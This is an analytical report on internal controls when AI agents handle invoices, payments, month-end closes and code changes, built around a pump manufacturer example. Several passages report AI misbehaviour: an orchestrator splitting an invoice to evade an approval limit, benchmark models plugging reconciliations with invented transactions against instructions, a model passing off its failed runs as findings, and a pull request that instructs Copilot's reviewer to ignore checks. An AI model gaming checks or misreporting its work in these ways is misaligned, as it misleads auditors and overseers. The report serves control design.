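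| Finance manager | – | Above $25,000 | – | – | – | None |
| Controller | – | Above $25,000 | – | – | – | None |
| Second accountant | – | – | – | – | Performs | None |

An ordinary access review could miss all three conflicts. The orchestrator cannot approve, pay or post anything itself, and only sends messages to agents that can. The IT administrator cannot approve an invoice but can rewrite the prompt of the agent that does, which is why COSO advises separating configuration from review. The payment agent can both pay suppliers and edit their records, because someone let it fix mistyped account numbers. But the first permission is at the bank and the second is in the purchasing system, so a review of either one alone would not show the conflict.

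Uniqus says an orchestrating agent can combine initiation, authorization, recording and custody unless the company designs the workflow to prevent it. A review of user access does not show what an agent can do through its tools.

### How segregation fails when every check passes

A shared service account is the simplest way for this to happen. To get a pilot running quickly, the manufacturer might have all its agents log in to the purchasing system under one account, with a single role called "invoice automation" that covers both matching and approval. A check for conflicting roles would then find only one role. If the company later discovers a bad approval, the log will show the same account at every step, so nobody can tell which agent made the mistake. Fisher and Galluzzo warn in *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),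 that shared credentials create gaps in accountability. They single out financial transactions as an area where proving who did what matters.

Letting each agent work under an employee's login can be worse. Suppose the matching agent uses the accounts payable clerk's login, and copies of the approval agent use the finance manager's and the controller's. The agents can then do anything those employees are authorized to do, including approve invoices above $25,000. The purchasing system checks that three different people handled the $48,000 invoice, finds three names and lets it through. The record shows that the clerk, the manager and the controller handled the invoice, when perhaps none of them opened it.

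Separate accounts would fix both problems, but the orchestrator could still undo the separation by instructing both the maker and the checker. The pump invoice reads "two lots of 20", and 20 pumps cost $24,000. An orchestrator told to clear invoices quickly might instruct the matching agent to enter the lots as two invoices. Companies often receive partial invoices, so each one matches part of the order. Each is below $25,000, so the approval agent approves both and the finance manager never sees them. KPMG warns that agents may exploit loopholes when they put finishing a task ahead of the company's wider objectives.

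The orchestrator can also weaken the check by controlling what the checker reads. If it sends the approval agent a summary that says "matched, no exceptions", the approval agent is only confirming the summary. KPMG adds that agents built on a shared model share its flaws, so one flaw "can instantly affect or bias all agents". It contrasts this with a team of people, whose different perspectives act as natural checks, but offers no measurements to support this. KPMG also asks whether the orchestrator can choose which model an agent uses. If it can, a maker and a checker that the company set up on different models might end up on the same one.

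The last failure is visible only when someone compares the purchasing system, the ledger and the bank records. Suppose a criminal intercepts the genuine pump invoice, changes the bank details and sends it on. The payment agent notices that the account on the invoice differs from the one in the supplier's record and mistakenly updates the record to match.

| Step | System | What the system checks | Result |
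|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent changes the supplier's bank account | Purchasing | The agent may edit bank details | Pass |
| Matching agent compares the documents | Purchasing | Quantity and price agree | Pass |
| Finance manager and controller approve | Purchasing | Two people with enough authority | Pass |
| Payment agent transfers $48,000 | Bank | The agent may release payments | Pass |
| Matching agent posts the transaction | Ledger | The entry balances and has an approved invoice | Pass |
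| Second accountant reconciles | Ledger and bank statement | Amounts and dates agree | Pass |

Both approvers may have read the invoice carefully, but the pumps had arrived, the price was right, and neither had a reason to compare the bank account with last month's. The manufacturer will probably learn of the theft when the supplier asks for its money. Uniqus notes that fraud through compromised business email depends on changing bank details.

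### A check along the whole transaction

A conventional conflict check tests for static separation by looking up each account's roles in a system and reporting any forbidden pair, such as "maintain suppliers" and "release payments". To run the check across several systems, a company has to know which accounts belong to the same party, and even then the check won't show who can instruct or configure whom.

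A check of the whole transaction starts with the invoice and collects every action that affected the payment, including recent changes to the supplier's record. For each action, it identifies the agent or person that performed it, who gave the instruction, and anyone who could edit the agent's settings at the time. It then matches the actions to the five duties in the matrix and flags any party that appears under two. On the intercepted invoice, the payment agent would appear under "create supplier" and "pay", and the software could hold the transfer.

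The check works only if records of the same transaction can be matched across the three systems. The purchasing system may list it by invoice number, the ledger by journal entry and the bank by payment reference. PwC therefore recommends shared identifiers and centralized logs that cover a transaction from start to final posting. The check also has to finish before payment, because a nightly report would show the conflict only after the $48,000 had been paid.

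If the check flags every instruction from the orchestrator, it will flag every invoice. The manufacturer can avoid this by limiting what the orchestrator may send to the approval agent, for example to only an invoice number. The approval agent would then fetch the order, receipt and invoice itself. The orchestrator would control when the approval agent runs but could not influence its conclusion. The two agents would each have to read the same documents, but the extra model usage would probably cost very little compared with a wrong payment.

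PwC illustrates the problem with the example of a technology company that connects agents in four business systems. One agent closes sales, another posts the revenue, a third buys outside services to fulfill the contracts, and a fourth updates commissions. No agent has conflicting access, and the company passes every access review. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the commission exceeded the company's margin.

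PwC does not name the company or say whether the case is real. Nobody had written a rule comparing commissions with margins, which explains the mistake more simply than a failure of segregation does. Four departments of people working separately could have made the same mistake. The scenario is better evidence that companies need to look across systems than that they need to separate agents' duties.

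KPMG, PwC and Uniqus sell audit or advisory services related to the risks they describe, and none reports how often these failures occur. NIST sells no such services and independently describes the danger of shared credentials, broad access and agents acting as their users. But its August post draws on public comments and conversations with industry, and also gives no failure rates for finance. A company can easily verify the mechanisms in its own systems. For example, the manufacturer could send an invoice with altered bank details through a test copy of its workflow and see whether anything stops the payment.

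### What the remedies do and what they cost

| Remedy | Mechanism | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity for each agent | Each agent has its own account and credentials, tied to a responsible person | Up to 15 accounts for five agents in three systems |
| Least privilege | An agent can use only the tools and data its task requires | Unusual invoices wait for a person |
| Limits by amount | The system refuses an agent's action above a set sum | More invoices go to people |
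| Rules per transaction | Software checks who took part in earlier steps before allowing the next | Connections and shared identifiers across systems |
| Separate administrators | One person configures the maker and another the checker | Two trained people, plus cover for absences |
| Logs for reconstruction | Each decision leaves its inputs, versions, actions and approvals | Storage, protection against editing, and time to review |
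| A human gate | Payment waits for a person above a stated threshold | Reviewers' time and attention |

The easiest improvement for the pump manufacturer is to stop the payment agent from editing bank details. Uniqus recommends that the agent processing invoices have no write access to supplier records, and that payment release depend on independent authorization and fixed checks that the agent proposing the payment cannot satisfy or alter. The supplier agent also reads outside messages, so a person should confirm any change to bank details by calling a number already on file. If the manufacturer has 400 suppliers, 5 percent of them change banks each year and each call takes 15 minutes, the calls will take five hours a year.

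Least privilege is harder to define for agents with open-ended tasks. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues, asks how a company can set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. An invoice process is easier because the company already knows the steps. The matching agent needs to read three documents and create an entry, and a request to do anything else is a good reason to stop.

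Agents with separate identities also need suitable credentials. An agent often proves its rights to another system by presenting an access token, a piece of data that an authorization service issues after checking the agent's identity. Anyone who steals an ordinary long-lived token can use it, so NIST recommends short-lived tokens with narrow permissions. In *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), the security blogger Darinor explains how a token can carry two identities under RFC 8693, an internet standard published in 2020. One field names the person who delegated the task, and the other names the agent performing it. A log could then show that the approval agent acted for the finance manager, rather than just the manager's name. Darinor cautions that nobody yet enforces the full chain of delegation, which matters when an orchestrator passes work to other agents.

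Newer specifications would narrow an agent's rights further. According to NIST, Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than traditional tokens, and another specification, Transaction Tokens, is designed to reduce rights as one agent delegates to another. The orchestrator might have the right to process the pump invoice, while the payment agent has only the right to send $48,000 to the supplier's confirmed account. An instruction hidden in the invoice could still mislead the payment agent, but a bank system that enforced the permission would reject a transfer to any other account.

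Dollar limits have to cover totals. In the split-invoice example, the manufacturer could apply its $25,000 limit to the purchase order, so any invoice against the $48,000 order would need the finance manager and the controller. A buyer might respond by splitting the order, so the company could also limit the total that agents may approve for one supplier in a month. Regular suppliers would reach this limit often, even when nothing was wrong.

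The human gate covers only invoices above $25,000. Since $2 million is material for the manufacturer, 84 false invoices of $24,000 would be enough to cause a material misstatement without a person approving any of them. Lowering the gate would increase the workload. Suppose 24 of the company's 300 daily invoices exceed $25,000. At five minutes each, they take the finance manager and the controller two hours each per day. If 60 invoices exceed $10,000, a gate at that level would take each of them five hours. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. The company would get more from two hours of careful review, plus a random sample of smaller invoices, than from five hours of reflexive approvals.

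Appointing separate administrators addresses the problem in the IT administrator's row of the matrix. One employee could maintain the matching agent while someone outside that employee's chain of command maintains the approval agent. The rule should cover prompts as well as software, since Uniqus calls an untracked prompt edit an "unauthorized program change that happens to be written in English". It would also have to cover the orchestrator, because an administrator who can edit the orchestrator's prompt may be able to affect both agents. Small companies will find this remedy the hardest to afford, though an outside accountant could perhaps hold the second administrator's rights.

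COSO wants companies to log model versions and prompts, and Uniqus adds the data used, the validation results and the approvals. If a new model version turns out to misread "two lots", the manufacturer can use such a log to find every invoice that version handled. *NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Josh Robinson, chief audit executive at the space-station company Vast Space, who said auditors used to see people's judgment in handwritten notes, tick marks, emails and messages. "That has all been removed from the equation," Robinson said. Robinson was interviewed at a conference held by Workiva, which sells agents for this kind of work, but was speaking as an auditor who has to sign the results.

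### Government work on agent identity

NIST has described the problem in some detail but has not yet published a practice guide. Its February concept paper proposed that its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence build a working demonstration. The project would distinguish agents from people in access systems, link agents to the users who delegate to them, and record which agent took each action. The paper lists office work, security and software development as possible use cases. It does not list finance, but the same identity standards could apply to an invoice process.

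The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's November 2026 conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. On September 15, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. In October, it published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) as a follow-up to its August post. In November, the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term that a September executive order directed federal agencies to use in place of "AI".

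A separate NIST project is adapting the government's catalogue of security controls to AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists a planned set of controls for systems with several agents, which most closely matches the manufacturer's workflow. As of October 20, only the set for predictive AI had even an annotated outline. The government has the same difficulty with its own agents. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that federal agencies did not yet have a unified system for establishing agents' identities, as PYMNTS reported in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

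### What accounting software enforces

Until such guidance exists, a company depends heavily on the controls in its accounting software. Microsoft and Oracle take different approaches to an agent's identity.

Microsoft's Business Central, an accounting system for small and medium-sized companies, treats agents as users with their own permissions. When a person schedules a task for an agent built with the system's AI toolkit, the agent gets only the permissions they share. If the finance manager can approve invoices but not pay them, an agent working on a task the manager scheduled cannot pay them either, even if it has payment rights. This prevents a problem Protiviti found with software robots, in which a reviewer could trigger a robot with rights the reviewer lacked. But when an emailed invoice starts the process, nobody has scheduled the task, so the company should find out whose permissions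 apply.

Business Central also includes a ready-made Payables Agent, which reads emailed invoices and prepares drafts. The agent has its own user account. According to *The Complete Guide to Business Central AI Agents* by Tigunia, which resells the software, the system logs each action under the agent's identity. Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent (preview)* explains that a "Can configure" setting determines whether a user may change the agent's configuration or only work with its tasks, for example by reviewing and confirming its steps.

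This setting can stop a reviewer from configuring the agent, but as Microsoft describes it, it does not appear to stop someone who configures the agent from reviewing its work. The company would have to enforce that part of COSO's rule itself. Anyone with the system permission "Configure All Agents" can configure the Payables Agent without appearing on the agent's access list, so an auditor who checked only that list could miss an administrator.

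Agents in Oracle's Fusion applications run with the signed-in user's identity, roles and data access. In an example from Oracle's *Identity propagation, agent-team building blocks, security personas, and layered controls*, a manager asks an agent about an employee, and the agent can use only the employee data that the manager can already access. Oracle still checks the user's rights when an agent's request passes through its integration software and back to Fusion. These checks stop employees from using an agent to exceed their own access, but they don't separate conflicting duties that a user already has. A company also needs to record the agent as well as the user to know whether a person made the decision.

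Oracle leaves the analysis of segregation of duties to the customer. It advises looking for conflicts before building a workflow, because combining several steps into one can cause problems. Human approval can also be optional. *Simplify Oracle Fusion Role Reviews with AI Agent*, a walkthrough by the consultancy Doyensys, leaves the approval setting off for a tool that only reads information. That is sensible, but a company should check that approval is turned on for any tool that posts transactions or makes payments.

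These controls also apply only within the vendor's product. In a passage that Tigunia quotes, Microsoft says it intentionally separates the work of agents inside Business Central from "cross-system orchestration". The manufacturer could therefore set every permission in Business Central correctly and still have one agent that both changes a bank account there and releases the payment at the bank.

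A vendor's SOC 1 report may not be enough, so KPMG suggests that customers ask whether the report has specific control objectives for agents or covers them under the objectives for the whole accounting system. If the vendor's agent depends on another company's service, such as an AI model provider's, the customer may need that company's report too.

SOC 1 reports also list controls that the vendor expects its customers to perform. As vendors add AI to their products, KPMG expects companies to rely more on these controls and to have people perform them. Microsoft tells users of the Payables Agent to "always review drafts before approval". If the manufacturer gives that review to its approval agent, it has automated the step that Microsoft relies on to catch the first agent's mistakes. The manufacturer's auditor would then need evidence that the approval agent catches those mistakes. If the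 approval agent is the manufacturer's own, the vendor's report cannot provide that evidence.

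## Trials in which AI models kept the books

An auditor who treats an AI agent as the performer of a control needs evidence that the agent is both authorized and competent to perform it. A company can establish the agent's authority with a written delegation and an enforced dollar limit. The most direct public evidence of competence comes from trials in which researchers gave AI models a set of accounts to work on and compared the results with an accountant's.

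### A year of month-end closes

Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, published AccountingBench in 2025. The benchmark had AI models close the books month after month, using a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue. Closing a month means recording its transactions in the right accounts, reconciling the balances with outside records such as bank statements, and finalizing the figures before the next month's work begins. A certified public accountant's version of the same books served as the baseline. The models could write and run their own Python tools, so they did not have to do arithmetic unaided.

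Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025) quotes Penrose's finding that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's in the first month. Over the following months every model accumulated errors, and balances ended up more than 15 percent off, or about half a million dollars. On the pump manufacturer's $60 million of annual purchases, a 1 percent error would be $600,000, well below the company's $2 million materiality threshold, while a 15 percent error would be $9 million.

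Errors compound in bookkeeping because each month opens with the balances from the month before. Penrose found that models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data and then struggled to correct the mistake. Suppose an agent books the $48,000 pump invoice in January as a repair expense. In February, a stock count finds 40 pumps missing from the ledger. An accountant would trace the difference back to January and reverse the entry. An agent that looks only at February might add the pumps to inventory and record a $48,000 gain to balance the entry. The profit for the year looks right, but the accounts contain a false expense and a false gain, and every later comparison of repair costs uses a wrong figure.

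Several generations of models have replaced the ones Penrose tested, so the 15 percent figure is out of date. How the tested models got past the checks matters more for internal control.

### Forced reconciliations

The models consistently passed Penrose's reconciliation checks even as their books became inaccurate. A Hacker News discussion quotes Penrose as explaining that a model could pass the checks by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones", which Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do.

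In accounting, a plug is an entry whose only purpose is to make two figures agree. People post plugs too, and one commenter in the same discussion called the practice very common among bookkeepers but gave no evidence.

A plug does more damage than an ordinary mistake. Suppose the manufacturer's treasury analyst diverts $48,000 without posting the transfer. At month-end the ledger shows $960,000 in cash and the bank statement shows $912,000. An agent that reconciles the account badly might report a difference of $46,000, but somebody would still investigate and find the missing money. If the agent instead forces the reconciliation by posting a $48,000 "prepayment to supplier", the ledger falls to $912,000 and matches the bank statement. The file then shows a dated, completed reconciliation with no exceptions.

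The bank reconciliation was supposed to catch the theft. The agent kept it from doing so and also produced the evidence an auditor would use to conclude that it worked. An auditor will find nothing wrong in the file unless they ask for the document supporting the prepayment. The problem won't reappear next month, because the ledger and the bank now start from the same balance. A company that judges the control by counting unresolved differences will think it has improved.

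Penrose's setup let the same model post entries and reconcile them, a conflict of duties that the manufacturer would not allow in a person. The reconciling agent should have read-only access to the ledger, and the bank data should come directly from the bank. The agent could still explain the $48,000 away as a payment in transit, so a fixed program should list every such item that has not cleared within, say, ten days. To stop an agent from supporting a payment with an unrelated transaction, the program should also block the use of one invoice to justify two payments.

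A program can also recompute what an agent reports. According to PulseAugur's *New benchmark reveals LLMs struggle with multi-document accounting reconciliation*, the FinBalance benchmark found significant gaps between the balance sheets that models reported and the ones their own journal entries produced. Ordinary accounting software would expose such gaps immediately because it builds the balance sheet from the entries.

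### What newer models can do

Mercor, an AI training company, and Ramp, a finance software company, built the most detailed test of 2026. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes its 160 tasks, set in ten fictional companies, each frozen at a month-end close. Forty-two accounting experts, with a median of 11 years' experience, helped create the test. A typical task required the model to find and read seven or eight files, some of which contained deliberate traps. The experts also wrote an average of about 14 criteria for each task, and a separate AI model graded the answers against them. This model agreed with the majority view of three human experts on 97.1 percent of the criteria they checked.

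Nine models attempted every task eight times. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the criteria on average.

| Type of task | Tasks | Best average score | Best model | Similar work at the pump manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 61 | 59.4% | Claude Fable 5 | Compare the ledger with the bank statement |
| Data entry | 26 | 58.6% | Claude Fable 5 | Post the $48,000 invoice |
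| Variance analysis | 28 | 57.2% | Muse Spark 1.1 | Explain why spending on parts rose by a third |
| Schedules and accruals | 45 | 51.0% | Claude Fable 5 | Record pumps received but not yet invoiced |

Completely correct answers were much rarer. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved the highest share of tasks at least once in eight attempts, at 21.5 percent. No model solved more than 2.6 percent of the tasks on all eight attempts. For 93 of the 160 tasks, no model gave a completely correct answer on any attempt.

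A company repeats the same controls many times, so it needs an agent that performs them consistently. If an agent completes a monthly reconciliation correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it has only a 54 percent chance of completing a year of reconciliations without a mistake. One successful demonstration before the company buys the agent is very weak evidence of consistency.

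One worked example resembles a forced reconciliation, although the model invented nothing. A law firm had paid contract attorneys $23,500 for work on a client's case and recorded the cost as an expense, although its rules required recording it as an asset. Muse Spark 1.1 compared the ledger of client advances with the general ledger, found zero in both, and reported that they agreed and that the general ledger needed no dollar adjustment. Both showed zero because the $23,500 was missing from each. The model had retrieved the relevant bills but never opened the document that authorized the firm to treat them as an asset. It still met 11 of the 24 criteria.

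Benchek and colleagues classified 74 low-scoring attempts by the three best models. Reasoning failures accounted for 59 to 79 percent of each model's total, and none of the 74 came from misusing a tool. In one attempt, Claude Fable 5 accepted a program director's report as a donor's written authorization and released $15,000 of restricted money. An agent at the pump manufacturer would make the same mistake if it accepted an email from the buyer as the finance manager's approval. Even an agent that reads every document correctly can fail to perform a control if it doesn't recognize who has the authority to approve.

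Scores also depended heavily on the spending limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8 percent with a budget of $1 per task and 55.2 percent with a budget of $50. An employee who lowers the limit to save money could therefore make a control ineffective without changing the model or its prompt, so a company should put the limit under change control as well.

These scores are not error rates for ordinary invoices, because Benchek and colleagues chose tasks from sets on which three leading models had done badly. They also excluded any task that required the model to ask a person a question, which a sensible accountant would often do. Successors to the tested models have come out since July. The low consistency is harder to dismiss, because the models had all the files they needed and attempted the same task eight times.

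Models score higher in tests of simpler work. ERP News reported in April 2026 that, in a benchmark from the software vendor DualEntry, models exceeded 90 percent on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but did far worse on month-end closing. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports a later run in which no model passed 85 percent overall. DualEntry's *AI Accounting Benchmark* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 38.6 percent, while its *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026) gives the next version, Claude Opus 4.7, 79.2 percent. Some of that difference may come from changes to the test, so the figures need some caution.

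Digits, which sells AI accounting software, tested how well models assign transactions to accounts. In the company's January 2026 white paper, Hapke, Pu and colleagues found that none of 19 general-purpose models assigned more than 73 percent of 17,792 transactions correctly. Digits later reported 87 percent accuracy for the best frontier model and noted that accuracy rises with more context, such as past transactions and business rules. That makes sense, since a bank line alone doesn't show whether a taxi ride was a sales trip or a delivery.

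*Crypto Accounting Bench* (September 2026) requires a model to produce the exact entry that one of seven real organizations posted for a transaction in crypto-assets. Using real ledgers avoids the artificiality of fictional companies but assumes that the organization's own accountants got the entry right.

In 2025, ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, tested several generative AI systems on audit work for a fictional company. The output looked polished but did not mention that a new finance director and high turnover among finance staff might point to weak controls. The systems also differed in their assessments of risk and materiality. They too were older models, and a company should repeat a similar test before relying on an agent to review controls.

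### The standard an employer would apply

Benchmarks usually award partial credit, but a controller either accepts a reconciliation or sends it back. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tried to measure this difference by giving models its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round, in areas such as graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the context a new employee would have. It got one attempt at each task and no help.

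Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call that a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of that work if an employee had submitted it. They had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

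The November round tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A high benchmark rank is therefore not evidence that an agent's work would be acceptable to a company.

None of Epoch's tasks involved accounting, and matching invoices is much better defined than planning research, but one of the October failures could easily happen in a finance department. GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low in an experiment on other models, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. An agent that loaded only part of the manufacturer's goods receipts could similarly produce a careful-looking report of many missing deliveries.

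### How well people review an agent's accounting

Most companies plan to have a person check the agent's work, so how well the two perform together matters more than how well the agent performs alone. The main field evidence comes from *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), for which Choi and Xie worked with a company that sells AI accounting software, surveyed 277 accountants and analyzed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. According to a blog post on the paper, *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), nine of the accountants worked for a partner firm and almost all the others used its software. Accountants who disliked the product had probably stopped using it, so the survey may make AI look better than it is.

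Accountants who used AI supported 55 percent more clients a week, finished the monthly close 7.5 days sooner and moved about 8.5 percent of their time from data entry to other work, such as talking to clients and checking quality. Their ledgers contained 12 percent more detail. Still, 62 percent of the accountants worried about errors, according to CFO Dive.

Firms in the study chose whether to adopt AI, and well-run firms may adopt it sooner. To deal with this, Choi and Xie registered a plan in April 2025 for an experiment in which about 300 accountants would categorize transactions and reconcile accounts, some with AI and some without.

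According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of the research, senior accountants stepped in when the system's confidence dropped, while junior staff were more likely to accept its output at face value, even when the system had flagged it as uncertain. This undermines the manufacturer's practice of posting confident matches automatically and sending the rest to a clerk. If the agent scores the "two lots of 20" invoice at 0.93 and sends it to an inexperienced clerk, the clerk may accept it without checking it.

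The senior accountants looked hardest where the software flagged uncertainty. This is an efficient use of their time only if the software reliably flags its errors. An unflagged error, such as the law firm's zero balances, would give them no reason to look.

The manufacturer can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by putting known errors in the queue. If it plants 40 wrong invoices in a month, with payment blocked, and the reviewers catch 20, its best estimate is that they catch half. With only 40 trials, though, the true share could plausibly be from a third to two-thirds. The planted errors should include some that the agent scored highly.

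### What a sample of 25 would reveal

Suppose the manufacturer grows until it receives 10,000 invoices a month. An agent processes all of them, reviewers correct half of its errors, and at month-end an accountant redoes 25 posted invoices chosen at random.

| Agent's error rate | Wrong invoices a month | Errors that reach the ledger | Chance that the sample contains no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 25 | 94% |
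| 1% | 100 | 50 | 88% |
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 78% |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 53% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 28% |

At a 2 percent error rate, 100 wrong invoices enter the ledger every month, and in nearly four months out of five the accountant finds none of them. The 1,200 errors in a year would be material if each overstated costs by about $1,700. If some overstated costs and others understated them, the errors would partly cancel out in the totals, but the company would still pay suppliers the wrong amounts.

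One wrong invoice in a sample of 25 suggests an error rate of 4 percent, but the result is statistically compatible with rates from about 0.1 to 20 percent. For a company that handles 10,000 invoices a month, that range runs from ten wrong invoices a month to 2,000.

A sample of 25 is useful for catching an agent that makes many errors. If an agent put 13 percent of invoices in the wrong account, as the best model in Digits' later test would have done, and nobody reviewed its work, the sample would contain no errors only about 3 percent of the time. But a sample this small cannot distinguish an agent that gets 1 percent wrong from one that gets 0.1 percent wrong, a difference of 90 invoices a month at this volume.

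It is hard to say whether a 2 percent error rate would be worse than that of the clerks the agent would replace, because sound figures for clerks' error rates are scarce. Hapke and colleagues compare AI systems with outsourced accountants, but their employer sells one of the systems, and the comparison covers only choosing an account, which is one part of a clerk's job. The manufacturer would do better to have an accountant redo several hundred invoices that its own clerks processed, before it hands the work to the agent.

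Combining twelve monthly samples of 25 invoices gives a sample of 300, enough to put the error rate below about 1 percent if none of the invoices is wrong. But the combined sample describes a single agent only if the agent's model, prompt, tools and spending limit stayed the same all year.

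## Approval of software changes written by agents

A company also has to control changes to the accounting software its agent works with, and developers increasingly use agents to write those changes. One altered line in a billing or ledger program can affect every later entry the program makes, so a company's rules on who may approve code are part of its internal control over financial reporting.

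Companies usually divide a software change among the person who writes it, a second person who reviews and approves it, and whoever releases it into live use. The controls over this process are called change management, and companies disclosed weaknesses in them long before agents wrote code. Auditors sample the year's changes to the systems behind the financial statements and check that the author of each change did not also approve and release it. TIBCO's *IT Controls to Consider*, a software vendor's document, warns that informal change management can let unauthorized code into key financial systems and make the financial statements inaccurate or incomplete.

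Benchmarking also depends on change management. If a developer can single-handedly change the manufacturer's three-way match, the auditor cannot assume that the match still blocks the invoices it blocked last year. Even when change management works, companies usually cannot benchmark controls in high-risk areas such as revenue, according to SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*.

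### GitHub's rules for its own agent

Many companies store and review their code on GitHub. A developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, which shows the altered lines and collects comments and approvals. Merging the pull request adds the change to the main version of the code. A company can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges, and GitHub does not let authors approve their own pull requests.

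GitHub Copilot includes an AI agent that writes code and opens pull requests, and a separate tool that reviews them. The coding agent appears as the author of its pull requests, and GitHub treats it like an outside contributor to an open-source project, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). But the developer who assigned the task appears as a co-author of the changes, according to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*.

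According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, as it stood in September 2026, when a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's approval does not count toward the required number, and another reviewer must approve the pull request before anyone can merge it. If GitHub treated Copilot as the only author, the developer could approve the change they had asked for.

GitHub has changed this rule. In July 2025, when the agent was still in preview, GitHub did not let requesters approve these pull requests. By May 2026, it let them approve but did not count the approval. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* still described the stricter rule in July 2026. Under either version the company needs another reviewer, but an auditor may see a requester's approval on the record that did not count.

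The rule has no effect unless the company requires approvals, and a repository's owners and administrators can merge a pull request that nobody has approved. The rule names Copilot, so a company that runs another agent under its own account should check whether the developer who instructed that agent can approve its work. Since August 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), anyone with write access can have the agent make changes by mentioning it in a comment. A reviewer could therefore have Copilot rewrite half of a colleague's pull request and then approve work the reviewer partly commissioned. GitHub's guidance on reviewing Copilot's output doesn't cover this case.

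### One fix with two names on it

Suppose the manufacturer's matching program blocks the $48,000 pump invoice because the order shows a quantity of 40 and the invoice shows 2, meaning two lots of 20. A developer asks an agent to make the program compare dollar totals whenever the units differ. The agent writes the change and tests it on the pump invoice, which now passes. The developer reads the code, sees that it does what they asked, and approves it. The record lists the agent as the author and the developer as the approver.

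The agent correctly implemented a mistaken request. The program used to compare the invoice with the goods receipt as well, but it now skips that comparison whenever the units differ. If the supplier delivers 30 pumps and bills for two lots of 20, the totals still agree, and the company pays $12,000 for pumps it never received. The developer checked the code against their own mistaken idea of what it should do, so the review could not reveal the error. Someone from accounts payable might have asked what happens to short deliveries.

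If 1 percent of the company's 300 daily invoices have such wording, the change affects 750 invoices a year. Just 167 overpayments of $12,000 would exceed the manufacturer's $2 million materiality level, even if nobody made another mistake.

A dishonest developer could do the same thing on purpose. An agent might refuse an openly fraudulent request, but this request looks like routine maintenance. If a human programmer wrote the change, the developer would need to deceive a colleague who may know the purchasing process or persuade that colleague to take part.

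The next table assumes that the manufacturer requires one approval and that Copilot's agent wrote the fix.

| Who approves the fix | Does the approval count on GitHub? | People who have judged the change |
|---|---|---|
| The developer who requested it | No | One |
| A colleague who reads the code | Yes | Two |
| A colleague who approves without reading it | Yes | One |
| Copilot's review tool, on default settings | No, it only comments | One |
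| Copilot's review tool, with approvals turned on | Yes | One |
| Nobody, because the requester is an administrator and merges it | No approval needed | One |

### When Copilot's approval counts

Until late summer 2026, GitHub Copilot's reviews did not count toward required approvals. On August 27, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot could fully review pull requests from its own coding agent. Automatic reviews of those pull requests had previously been limited. Five days later, GitHub announced that Copilot could submit approvals that count toward the requirement (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for an organization or a single repository and choose which files Copilot may approve. If someone adds new code after Copilot approves, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would a person's.

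With both features turned on, a developer could ask Copilot for the matching fix, have Copilot's review tool approve it, and merge it. GitHub's announcement makes no exception for changes that its own agent wrote, so a company should test whether its settings allow this sequence. The record would show an author, an approver and a person who merged the change, even though only one person was involved.

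The author of a change can also influence Copilot's review. Companies keep instructions for Copilot in files alongside their code, and GitHub says that Copilot reads the version of those files in the proposed change, so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. An author who alters the matching program could therefore use the same pull request to instruct Copilot to ignore quantity checks, which would defeat COSO's separation of configuration from review.

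Companies can limit the danger with a GitHub setting that requires a named team to approve changes to particular files (GitHub, *Required reviewer rule is now generally available*, 2026). The manufacturer could have a team of finance systems staff approve every change to the matching, ledger and payment code, and to the review tool's instructions. It could then let Copilot approve changes to documentation.

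GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot may miss problems, especially in large or complex changes, and advises companies to supplement its reviews with careful human review. A company that relied on Copilot's approval alone for changes to ledger code would go against GitHub's advice.

Since March 2026, GitHub has also let administrators turn off the requirement that a person approve automated workflows before they run on code from Copilot's agent. The requirement is on by default because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets, but administrators can turn it off to get test results faster.

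### The Kiro disruption at Amazon

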